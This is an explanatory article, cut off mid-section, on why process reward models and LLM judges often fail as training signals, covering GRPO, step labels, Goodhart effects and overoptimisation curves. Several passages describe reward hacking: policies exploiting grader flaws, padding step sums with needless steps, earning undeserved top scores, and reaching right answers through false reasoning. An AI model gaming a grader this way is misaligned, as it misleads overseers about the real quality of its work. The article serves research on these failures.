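# Process reward models and LLM judges: why they look promising and often fail as training signals

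## What process reward models and LLM judges are, and why they looked promising

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores reasoning one step at a time. An LLM judge is a large language model that grades a finished piece of work or picks the better of two. Developers use both in place of human graders to measure the quality of a model's outputs, choose the best of several outputs, or train a model to write better ones.

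The demand for such graders comes from tasks without an answer key. Code can compare a model's solution to an equation with the known answer, and unit tests can check a program it writes. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. No such check exists for an essay or a research plan, and even in mathematics the answer key covers only the final answer. PRMs seemed able to give feedback on the intermediate steps, and LLM judges on work that has no single correct answer.

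### Training a language model on rewards

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities by trial and error, without needing to show the model a correct solution. The model in training, called the policy, writes outputs for a set of prompts. A mechanical check or a grader gives each output a number, called the reward. An update to the model's weights then makes the tokens of high-reward outputs more likely and those of low-reward outputs less likely.

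"High" and "low" need a point of comparison. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It draws a group of G outputs to the same prompt, scores them all, and gives output i the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

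that is, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The advantage sets the direction and size of the push, and every token in the output gets the same one. Two restraints keep the policy from lurching: a cap on how far one update can profit from changing a token's probability, and a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself. The DeepSeekMath team drew 64 outputs per question.

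Take a school problem. A baker makes 12 trays of 15 rolls, throws away 20 burnt ones, packs the rest in bags of 8 and sells each bag for £3. How much does she earn? The right answer is £60. One solution from the policy runs:

1. 12 × 15 = 180 rolls.
2. 180 − 20 = 160 rolls left.
3. 160 ÷ 8 = 18 bags.
4. 18 × £3 = £54.
5. The answer is £54.

Suppose the policy writes four solutions, two of which reach £60. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. The mistake above is in step 3, but GRPO penalizes every token in the solution equally, including the correct multiplication in step 1.

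With enough samples this averages out, because step 1 also appears in solutions that succeed, but it does so slowly when solutions are long and successes are rare. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that most sampled solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so learning that one more has failed provides little information. If all four of the baker's solutions fail, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from them. Researchers call the difficulty of judging individual steps from the final outcome the credit-assignment problem, and scoring each step looks like the natural way to solve it.

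### Two meanings of a step score

An outcome reward model (ORM) gives a whole solution one score, an estimate of the probability that its final answer is right. A process reward model (PRM) gives a score after each step, based on the question and the steps so far. Papers differ in what this step score estimates.

In one usage, the score is the probability that the step is correct. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that such labels record whether a step is valid, which need not show whether the solution is on the right path. In the other usage, the score is the probability that a solution continuing from this point ends in the right answer. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines it as Pr(final answer is correct | problem, steps so far). Reinforcement learning researchers call this a value function, and a footnote in *Unsupervised Process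 Reward Models* (2026) cautions that the literature sometimes calls it a PRM.

A step's correctness can easily differ from its value, the chance of reaching the right answer from that point. Inserting "160 is an even number" after step 2 adds a correct step but does not change the chance of reaching £60. Step 3 is wrong, but the chance of success after it is not quite zero, since a policy that rechecks its divisions may recover. How often it recovers depends on which model finishes the solution, so the same step can have a high value for a strong model and a low one for a weak model. Correctness can also be ambiguous, as in step 4, which does sound arithmetic on a wrong number. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* avoids this ambiguity by labelling only the position of the first error.

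*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) uses a variant of the second meaning as a baseline. The variant adds a term for the change in the chance of success from one step to the next, so the term is zero for a step that is true but doesn't change that chance.

### Where step labels come from

A PRM learns from examples of scored steps, and the most direct way to get them is to have people score the steps. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had annotators mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative one. This produced PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions. Annotators first had to match the researchers' own labels on at least 75% of a set of screening questions. Even so, roughly 20% of the labels are wrong, according to *DeepSeekMath*.

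In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues asked annotators to mark a step as a major mistake if it was incorrect, or if nobody could reach the right solution without undoing it. This label combines both meanings of a step score, whether the step is correct and whether it can still lead to the right solution.

Repeated completion replaces the annotator with an answer key. In the method of Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, a second model, the completer, starts from a given step and finishes the solution several times over. The share of completions that reach the known answer is the step's soft label. The hard label is 1 if any completion reaches it and 0 otherwise. For the baker's problem, with invented counts, the labels might look like this:

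| Step | Human label | Completions reaching £60 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 12 × 15 = 180 | correct | 7 of 8 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 2. 180 − 20 = 160 | correct | 7 of 8 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 3. 160 ÷ 8 = 18 | incorrect | 1 of 8 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 4. 18 × £3 = £54 | none | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. The answer is £54 | none | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The hard rule marks the faulty step 3 as correct because one completion happened to redo the division. When Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand, the hard labels matched theirs 86% of the time with four completions per step. Agreement fell as they added completions, which they attributed to false positives like this one.

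The remaining source of step labels is an LLM that reads the solution and marks each step. Lightman and colleagues used their largest PRM this way to produce training data for smaller ones, and counted a step as wrong whenever the large model gave the negative label a probability above 20%. This method needs neither annotators nor an answer key, so developers can use it in subjects where there is no reference answer to check completions against, but the labels can be no more accurate than the model that produces them. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes VersaPRM, a PRM for several domains whose developers labelled most of their data automatically and checked a small part by hand.

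Some newer work tries to avoid using step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a checking model only for correctly predicting whether a solution's outcome is right, on the theory that the model will need to find the faulty steps to do this.

### From step scores to one score

Ranking whole solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into one number. *VersaPRM* (2025) describes using the last score, the minimum or the average. Lightman and colleagues used the product, and reinforcement learning usually uses the sum. Suppose a PRM scores the five steps of a flawed solution 0.98, 0.95, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.50, and those of a correct solution 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94.

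| Rule | Flawed solution | Correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Sum | 3.23 | 4.69 |

Using the last step's score for the whole solution suits a PRM that estimates the chance of reaching a right answer, because no later step can go wrong. Multiplying the step scores suits a PRM that estimates whether each step is correct. If each score is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier ones were, the product is the probability that all of them are. The product also slightly penalizes long solutions. Lightman and colleagues found little difference between the product and the minimum for picking the best of many solutions (78.2% against 77.6% of problems solved).

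Summing the scores is more misleading, because padding can raise the total. If two unnecessary remarks, each scoring 0.95, are added to the flawed solution, its total rises to 5.13, higher than the correct solution's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, avoids this problem by defining a step's reward as the logarithm of its probability of being correct. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so padding cannot raise the total, and their sum is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities.

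In the step-by-step version of GRPO, *DeepSeekMath* normalises all the step scores in a group together and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. If the group contains only the two solutions above, the flawed one gets about −2.9 on step 1, −4.2 on step 3 and −1.2 on step 5. The faulty division in step 3 now gets the largest penalty, but the penalty on step 1 is still substantial because its total includes the scores of all later steps.

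### LLM judges

An LLM judge can be an ordinary chat model with a grading instruction. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) described the basic forms. A pointwise judge scores a single answer, say from 1 to 10. A pairwise judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. The prompt for either kind can also include a reference answer, a known good solution for comparison.

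Pointwise scores can miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise comparison requires many more calls as the number of answers grows, because the number of pairs grows with its square. Comparing every pair in a GRPO group of 64 outputs would take 2,016 calls. A reference answer helps most where the judge might accept a wrong solution. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten mathematics questions with pairs of answers, in both orders, and in 14 of the 20 trials it accepted a wrong answer as correct. Prompting it to solve the problem first cut the failures to 6, and showing it an answer that GPT-4 had produced separately beforehand cut them to 3. The drop is large, though the sample is only ten questions.

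Developers have since built on these forms. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, covers fine-tuned judges, panels of several models, and a pairwise judge that first writes its own reference answer. *FairJudge* (2026) lists judges that use a rubric, a written set of criteria. For the baker's problem, the criteria might be that the solution subtracts the burnt rolls before packing and that each line follows from the one before.

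That last criterion looks like process supervision, and PRMs and LLM judges do overlap. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues describe "generative" PRMs, which write a critique of a step before scoring it. *FaithMed* (2026), on medical reasoning, has a judge grade each step against the rubric items that apply to it, such as how well the step appraises the evidence it retrieved, and uses the result as a reward.

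### The results that raised hopes

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first full comparison of step and outcome feedback on a language task, using the grade-school word problems in the GSM8K dataset. They measured both wrong final answers and "trace errors", which are solutions with a right answer but at least one wrong step. They trained one 70-billion-parameter model to imitate worked solutions and another by reinforcement learning from final answers alone. With a majority vote over 96 samples, the two had similar final-answer error rates, 22.3% for the imitation model and 23.5% for the outcome-trained model, but their trace error rates were 11.4% and 19.8%. In one solution, the outcome-trained model reached the right number of face masks using the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

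Reranking the imitating model's samples with a grader helped a great deal. An ORM reduced final-answer error to 14.8% and trace error to 4.4%, and a PRM reduced them to 14.1% and 3.5%. The PRM was barely ahead, and the trace-error estimates rest on 200 problems per model and shift by several points with the strictness of the raters. The PRM had only 1,560 annotated solutions to train on. The ORM's step-by-step predictions agreed better with human step labels (85%) than with the outcome labels it had trained on (77%). The team suspected that recognising sound steps is easier than working out the answer.

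Lightman and colleagues greatly strengthened the case for step labels. They used a larger base model (GPT-4), far more labels, and the harder competition problems of the MATH dataset. A fixed model generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, and a grader picked one (best-of-n). The PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems. The ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. They also tested 234 questions from science and mathematics exams too recent to be in the model's training data. With 100 solutions per question, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

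The two graders had learned from different solutions, so the team ran a more controlled test on small models. They labelled the same training sets in three ways: steps marked by the large PRM, whole solutions marked by the large PRM, and whole solutions marked by their final answers. Graders trained on step labels performed best at every amount of data. This is the best evidence in the paper that the step labels themselves caused the improvement.

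Process reward models also appealed to people worried about AI safety. Safer methods often reduce performance, a loss known as the alignment tax, but this method rewarded reasoning that humans can follow and endorse, and it also solved more problems. Uesato and colleagues had also argued that a system rewarded for users' eventual satisfaction may gain by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead grade each action on its own merits, the system gets no reward for such later effects.

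*Math-Shepherd* did not need human annotators. Wang and colleagues labeled the steps of about 440,000 solutions using completions alone. When their PRM chose among 256 solutions per problem from a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, its choice was correct on 47.0% of a 500-problem MATH test set, against 45.3% for an ORM and 45.4% for a majority vote. The lead was larger with some other models. They also used the PRM's scores in training, where PPO with a reward after each step raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with a single reward from an ORM raised the same model to 81.8% and 31.3%, so about 60% of the gain did not depend on scoring steps.

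The founding result for LLM judges was that they agreed with people. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six chat models to 80 two-turn questions, on topics from creative writing to coding, and about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. When GPT-4 compared pairs of first-turn answers, it agreed with a human vote 85% of the time, while two humans agreed 81% of the time. Since GPT-4 seemed as reliable as a second human and cost much less, it was an obvious candidate for supplying the reward in training.

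Those percentages exclude ties, including cases where GPT-4 changed its pick when the answers swapped places. This sensitivity to order is one of several judge biases the paper records. With ties included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% between humans. Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the models, from about 70% when they were evenly matched to nearly 100% when one was far better. A training run compares a single policy's outputs for the same prompt, which is probably closer to the evenly matched case.

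Most of this evidence comes from graders that scored or selected the outputs of models that had not been trained against them. Zheng and colleagues trained no model on GPT-4's verdicts, and Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the generator against their graders. Uesato and colleagues did train against their graders, but for only five rounds, and in each round the policy imitated the outputs the grader had ranked highest. The PRM gave no better result than the ORM (12.9% against 12.7% final-answer error). Whether a policy is trained against the grader matters because training moves it towards whatever the grader scores highly. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that a policy optimised directly on a PRM's outputs can exploit systematic flaws in the PRM, so that the score rises without better reasoning, which researchers call reward hacking.

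*Math-Shepherd* gave an early sign that a PRM can become less useful as the policy improves. Before PPO, selection by the PRM beat a majority vote on the MATH test set, 37.3% to 35.1%. After PPO, it did worse than the majority vote, 41.1% to 42.3%, and Wang and colleagues suggested that the original PRM was no longer good enough for the stronger policy. *DeepSeekMath* addressed the same concern by retraining the grader on the policy's new outputs during training. None of the four early studies reported whether the quality of a policy's work keeps rising with its score when it trains for a long time against a fixed grader.

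## Theory: regression toward the mean when an imperfect score is optimised

The grader has usually overrated the highest-scoring output in a batch. The score is high partly because the output is good and partly because the grader's error happened to be favourable, so the output's true quality tends to be closer to the average than its score is. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean. It occurs even when a grader is right on average, and on its own it makes optimisation less productive but not harmful. Explaining why outputs can get worse while their scores rise requires further assumptions about the grader's errors.

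### The expected quality of a high scorer

An output's score is S = Q + E, where Q is its true quality and E is the grader's error. Suppose Q and E are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves), Q with mean μ and variance σ_Q², and E with mean zero and variance σ_E². The score then has mean μ and variance σ_Q² + σ_E².

To find the expected quality at a given score, look for a fraction ρ such that the remainder Q − ρS has no correlation with S. The covariance of the two is σ_Q² − ρ(σ_Q² + σ_E²), which is zero when

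$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

For variables that are jointly normal, zero correlation means independence. Knowing the score therefore gives no information about Q − ρS, whose expected value stays at μ − ρμ. Adding back ρs gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S = s] = \mu + \rho\,(s - \mu)$$

The fraction ρ is the score's reliability, the share of its variance that comes from quality. The expected quality equals the score when ρ is 1 and the mean when ρ is 0.

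Suppose a policy's outputs have a mean quality of 0, and quality and error each have variance 1. The reliability is one half, and the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 100 outputs scores about 3.5. Its expected quality is half that, about 1.8. With a perfect grader, the best of 100 outputs would have an expected quality of 2.5, and 16 outputs would be enough to reach 1.8. The noisy grader would need about 3,000 outputs to reach 2.5.

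The winner's expected gain over the mean is always √ρ times the gain with a perfect grader, where √ρ is the correlation between score and quality. Stronger selection therefore keeps raising the winner's expected quality in this model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the same formula and show that it holds approximately when the error isn't normal but stays within a narrow range. They point out that if this were the only effect, true quality would rise whenever the score did.

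These assumptions hold only loosely for language models. A mathematics answer is either right or wrong, so its quality is not normally distributed. If the errors on right and wrong answers have the same normal distribution, the probability that an answer is right still rises with its score, but along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The independence assumption is less likely to hold, since a grader may make larger errors on some kinds of output than on others.

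### Three effects under one name

People use "regression toward the mean" for three effects that have different causes and fixes: the selection effect above, score compression, and a policy's drift towards bland, average outputs.

The selection effect from picking extreme cases out of a noisy ranking is also called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) takes the term from a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant, and gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. It calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayesian reasoning gives the right correction, which is to shrink each score towards the mean according to its reliability. That lowers the forecast for the winner from 3.5 to 1.8, but if all scores are equally reliable, the same output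 still ranks first. Choosing a better output requires less noise in the scores. Averaging four independent gradings would cut the error variance from 1 to 0.25, raise the reliability to 0.8, and raise the expected quality of the best of 100 to about 2.2.

Score compression means that a grader scores weak work too high and strong work too low. It occurs even without selection, and plotting score against quality across all outputs gives a slope below 1. Compression is not always a fault, because the best forecast of quality from imperfect evidence is a score shrunk toward the mean, whose slope against true quality is ρ. A model trained to minimise squared error will therefore learn to compress its scores. Rescaling them to restore their range also amplifies the noise.

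A policy's outputs can become bland because the grader scores safe, ordinary text highly, or because training concentrates probability on a few outputs. Regression toward the mean is not the cause, since nothing in the derivation pulls outputs towards the average, and the best of 100 is well above average. The remedies are to change what earns reward or to preserve variety during training. A less noisy grader with the same bias towards ordinary text would only make the policy bland faster.

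### Compressed scores under GRPO

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancels any uniform compression of the scores. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves that multiplying all scores in a group by the same positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the advantages unchanged (ignoring a small constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero). If a judge compresses the scores of four essays from 2, 4, 6 and 8 to 4.4, 4.8, 5.2 and 5.6, the policy receives the same update.

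Compression does damage when it shrinks the differences due to quality but not the noise. Let the reward be bQ + E, with a standard deviation of 1 for quality and 0.5 for noise. The correlation of reward with quality is

$$\frac{b}{\sqrt{b^2 + 0.25}}$$

which is about 0.89 when the slope b is 1 and 0.51 when it is 0.3. GRPO scales the advantages to the same spread in both cases, so the updates are as large as before. But quality now accounts for only 26% of the variance in the advantages, down from 80%.

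The noise is sometimes large enough to push the policy in the wrong direction. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models a judge's score as the true reward plus independent normal noise, and examines when an output better than its group's mean still receives a positive advantage. With the numbers above and a group of 64, an output one standard deviation better than the mean gets a negative advantage 2% of the time at slope 1 and 27% of the time at slope 0.3. Most outputs are closer to the mean than that, so their advantages have the wrong sign more often.

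Dividing by the group's spread turns small, meaningless differences into large updates. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) found that rewards in some groups were identical except for sampling noise with a variance of around 0.00001. GRPO scaled this noise up to ordinary size, the advantages became random, and training failed. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the spread fixed the problem. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) made the same change when training with a learned reward model on tasks without verifiable answers, and improved both the quality and the variety of the outputs. The change made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise, as the theory predicts.

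Whole-number scores add a further problem because they often tie, and as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) notes, a group of identical rewards gives no useful advantage. Suppose a judge gives 7 out of 10 to 90% of a policy's answers and 8 to the rest. If scores are independent, about 43% of groups of eight will consist entirely of sevens and have no effect on the policy. Another 38% will contain a single 8. *Many Right Answers* calculates, using the sample standard deviation, that this answer gets an advantage of 2.47 and each of the sevens gets −0.35, the same as if the judge had given one answer 10 and the others 0. In groups of two, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes, dividing by the standard deviation preserves which score was higher but removes all information about the size of the gap.

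Drawing more outputs per prompt helps, though the number needed grows as the scores bunch together. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error in GRPO's estimate of the ideal update. Other things being equal, halving the variance of the rewards doubles this bound, and bringing it back down takes twice as many outputs. *Many Right Answers* analyses a different remedy, dividing by the spread of scores across the whole batch of prompts, so that a group with small differences gets proportionately small updates.

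### Accurate graders that teach slowly

Without the division by the group's spread, compressed scores lead to small updates, so the policy learns slowly even if the grader ranks every output correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formalises this with two measures. Accuracy is the share of output pairs that a reward model ranks in the right order. Reward variance is the variance of its scores over the outputs that the current policy is likely to write. Compressing the scores without changing their order lowers reward variance but leaves accuracy the same.

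They proved that the time needed to raise expected quality by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. Compressing a noiseless grader's scores to 0.3 of their range cuts the variance to 9% of its original value and multiplies this minimum time by about 2.2. They also showed that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long if the model gives nearly the same score to every output the policy is likely to write. Training can be much faster with a model that ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives one excellent output a far higher score than the rest. The best grader therefore depends on the policy, since a grader may give widely spread scores to one policy's outputs and nearly equal scores to another's.

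The lower bound on time applies to language models in general, but it assumes that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, whereas a real run estimates the gradient from a sample of outputs. The comparisons between graders also assume a "tabular" policy, in which every possible output has its own adjustable probability. In a real language model, making one output more likely also changes the probability of similar ones.

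Razin and colleagues tested the predictions by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that does not divide by the spread of rewards within the group. They used a strong reward model in place of human judgement and trained five weaker reward models on its scores. They also made a grader with perfect accuracy but low variance by shrinking the differences between the strong model's scores without changing their order.

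| Grader | Pairs ranked correctly (policy's own outputs) | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's own outputs | 66% | 0.63 |
| Trained only on other models' outputs | 59% | 0.31 |
| Stand-in for human judgement | 100% | 0.26 |
| The same, flattened | 100% | 0.11 |

Training on the flattened grader improved true quality much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the weaker reward models even worked better than training on the stand-in directly. Across the graders, the gain in true quality after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The negative correlation does not establish a general rule, because there were only a few graders and the researchers had flattened one on purpose. The average of variance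 and accuracy predicted the gain better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.94.

The advantage of high variance can also be temporary. With longer training against the weaker reward models, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a second experiment, the public reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and true quality did not rise to match. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant doesn't solve the problem, because it amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient. GRPO's division rescales the rewards in much the same way, separately for each group. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so none of this affects it, and a perfectly accurate grader is always the best.

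### Errors that training can find

Reinforcement learning differs from picking a single winner, and the difference matters for what noise does. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the standard derivation of the gradient that training follows. For an output y from a policy π with reward R(y), it is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\right]$$

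The reward R(y) for an output y multiplies the direction that would make y more likely. R(y) is the output's quality plus the grader's error, which averages e(y) for that output. If e(y) is the same for every output, its contribution averages to zero. A judge whose scores for the same output vary at random, but are right on average, would slow learning without misdirecting it.

A typical reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so its error on that text does not average out however often the policy writes it. Averaging repeated gradings or sampling a larger group of outputs doesn't help. Updates therefore favour outputs with large positive errors as well as high-quality outputs. Reward hacking exploits these errors, and researchers have observed it with both PRMs and LLM judges.

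Training also moves the policy towards outputs unlike those the grader learned from. Among ordinary answers, longer ones may usually be better, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Gao and colleagues use this example to explain how optimisation can keep adding length after it stops improving answers. Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart, where a relationship that holds over the normal range breaks down at the extremes. *Embedded Agency* compares the regressional form to interpolation and the extremal form to extrapolation, and warns that the extremal form is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply.

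### Heavy-tailed errors

The usual penalty on a policy's drift takes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as its measure of distance,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

where π₀ is the starting policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and its unit with natural logarithms is the nat. The hope is that a policy close to its starting point will stay among outputs that the grader can score well.

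Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that this hope can fail if the grader's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The policy can then obtain an enormous average score by occasionally writing an output that the grader vastly overrates. Suppose that the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so errors above 1,000 occur in one output in a billion. Raising their frequency to one in a thousand adds at least 1 to the average score and increases the KL divergence by only about 0.013 nats. Making errors above a million occur in one output in a million adds at least as much to the score and increases the divergence by about 0.00003 nats. If the error had a standard normal distribution, the first of these changes would increase the divergence by about 500 nats.

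A policy can thus have as high an average score as one likes with almost no KL divergence. If true quality has light tails, such a small divergence can barely change average quality, even though the score rises. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They found the same pattern for a simpler kind of optimisation, keeping only outputs whose score exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of the kept outputs returns to the ordinary average as the threshold rises. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also found that the tail of the error is decisive. They distinguished a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm.

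If error and quality are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises expected quality without limit. But quality does have an upper limit in a task such as a mathematics problem, where nothing is better than a right answer. Independence is also doubtful.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores on text from a chat model looked roughly normal. Scores on random tokens were harder to classify for the larger model, but consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores and found none that a policy could usefully exploit. A policy that wrote the best sequence 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 nats and gain about 0.03 in average score. Both models are small by current standards, and the search covered a tiny part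 of the possible inputs.

An LLM judge that scores from 1 to 10 cannot make a heavy-tailed error, because its scores have a maximum. That rules out catastrophic Goodhart through rare, enormous scores, but a policy could still learn to write answers that get an undeserved 10 every time. A PRM's step scores usually have a maximum too, but a policy can still raise their sum by adding unnecessary steps.

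Light tails are also not enough when the size of the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution. Outputs with quality between −1 and 1 receive a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and the grader scores all others perfectly. The error averages zero at every level of quality. Yet raising the threshold from 1 to 3 lowers the expected quality of the outputs that pass from about 0.74 to 0.34, because overrated middling outputs make up a larger share of them. At still higher thresholds, expected quality rises again, but only towards a limit of 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but this overlooks that the better outputs within the middling range are more likely to pass.) *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a general treatment that does not assume independent errors.

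### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as optimisation continues. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality and called them the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with this model and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. When they optimised a policy against a smaller model, the gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

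Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gold reward, measured from the starting policy's average, fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model's size and training data. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 100 outputs gives a divergence of 3.6 nats and a d of 1.9. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the peak would come at an n of about 150. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

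The team chose the formulas empirically, because they fitted the data well. The one for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. However, the team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

Regression toward the mean explains only part of these curves. With normal, independent error, the quality gained by best-of-n grows roughly in proportion to d, so noise would make the line less steep but not bend it downwards. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the shortfall in α to regressional Goodhart, and most of β to extremal Goodhart. Consistent with this, Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality, so outputs with the most favourable errors tend to have features that people dislike. They also allow that the reward models in the original experiment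 may have had heavy-tailed errors.

Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty did not raise the gold reward attainable at a given KL divergence and had much the same effect as stopping early, though the team cautioned that this finding may depend on the training settings.

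The formula for reinforcement learning also estimates how much retraining the grader might help. If developers retrain the grader k times at equal distances, the final gold reward rises by βd log k. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same after each retraining and that the distances add up. Even then, retraining reduces only the losses represented by β, not the regression effect in α.

The same formula also fits results from some methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard and found that the formula had half the error of a quadratic fit. This supports the shape of the curve, although the gold standard was again a model.

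That substitution is also the main limitation of the original experiment. Any mistake that the gold model shares with the smaller reward models counts as correct, so the curves don't measure the gap between the gold reward and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and warned that the formulas might not hold for models that can. They studied reward models trained on comparisons of whole answers, so the coefficients do not necessarily apply to PRMs or prompted LLM judges.

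The most recent extension asks how far one can optimise with a given amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the task as choosing among responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons as training data and a KL divergence of at most K, the expected gain cannot exceed

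$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Up to a point, a larger K allows a larger gain. Once K passes the logarithmic term, the data are the limit, and moving further from the starting policy risks overoptimisation with no higher ceiling to aim for. Extra data raise the ceiling slowly, since the logarithm grows slowly and the formula then takes its square root.

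Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward closely followed the square root of log M (R² = 0.992 for the smallest model without label noise), although log M itself fitted almost as well (0.990). They optimised by selecting or reweighting responses from a fixed model, and did not train a policy or use human preferences. They also located each peak from the gold reward, which developers cannot do when the grader is their only measure of quality.

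## Theory: when a reward for each step should help

A reward for each step should help most when the outcome gives little information about which step caused it. In the baker's problem, such a reward could penalize only the faulty division. Theory only partly supports this argument. A large set of outcomes already contains much of the information that step labels would add, and many ways of adding step rewards change which solution gets the highest reward.

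### What outcomes reveal about steps

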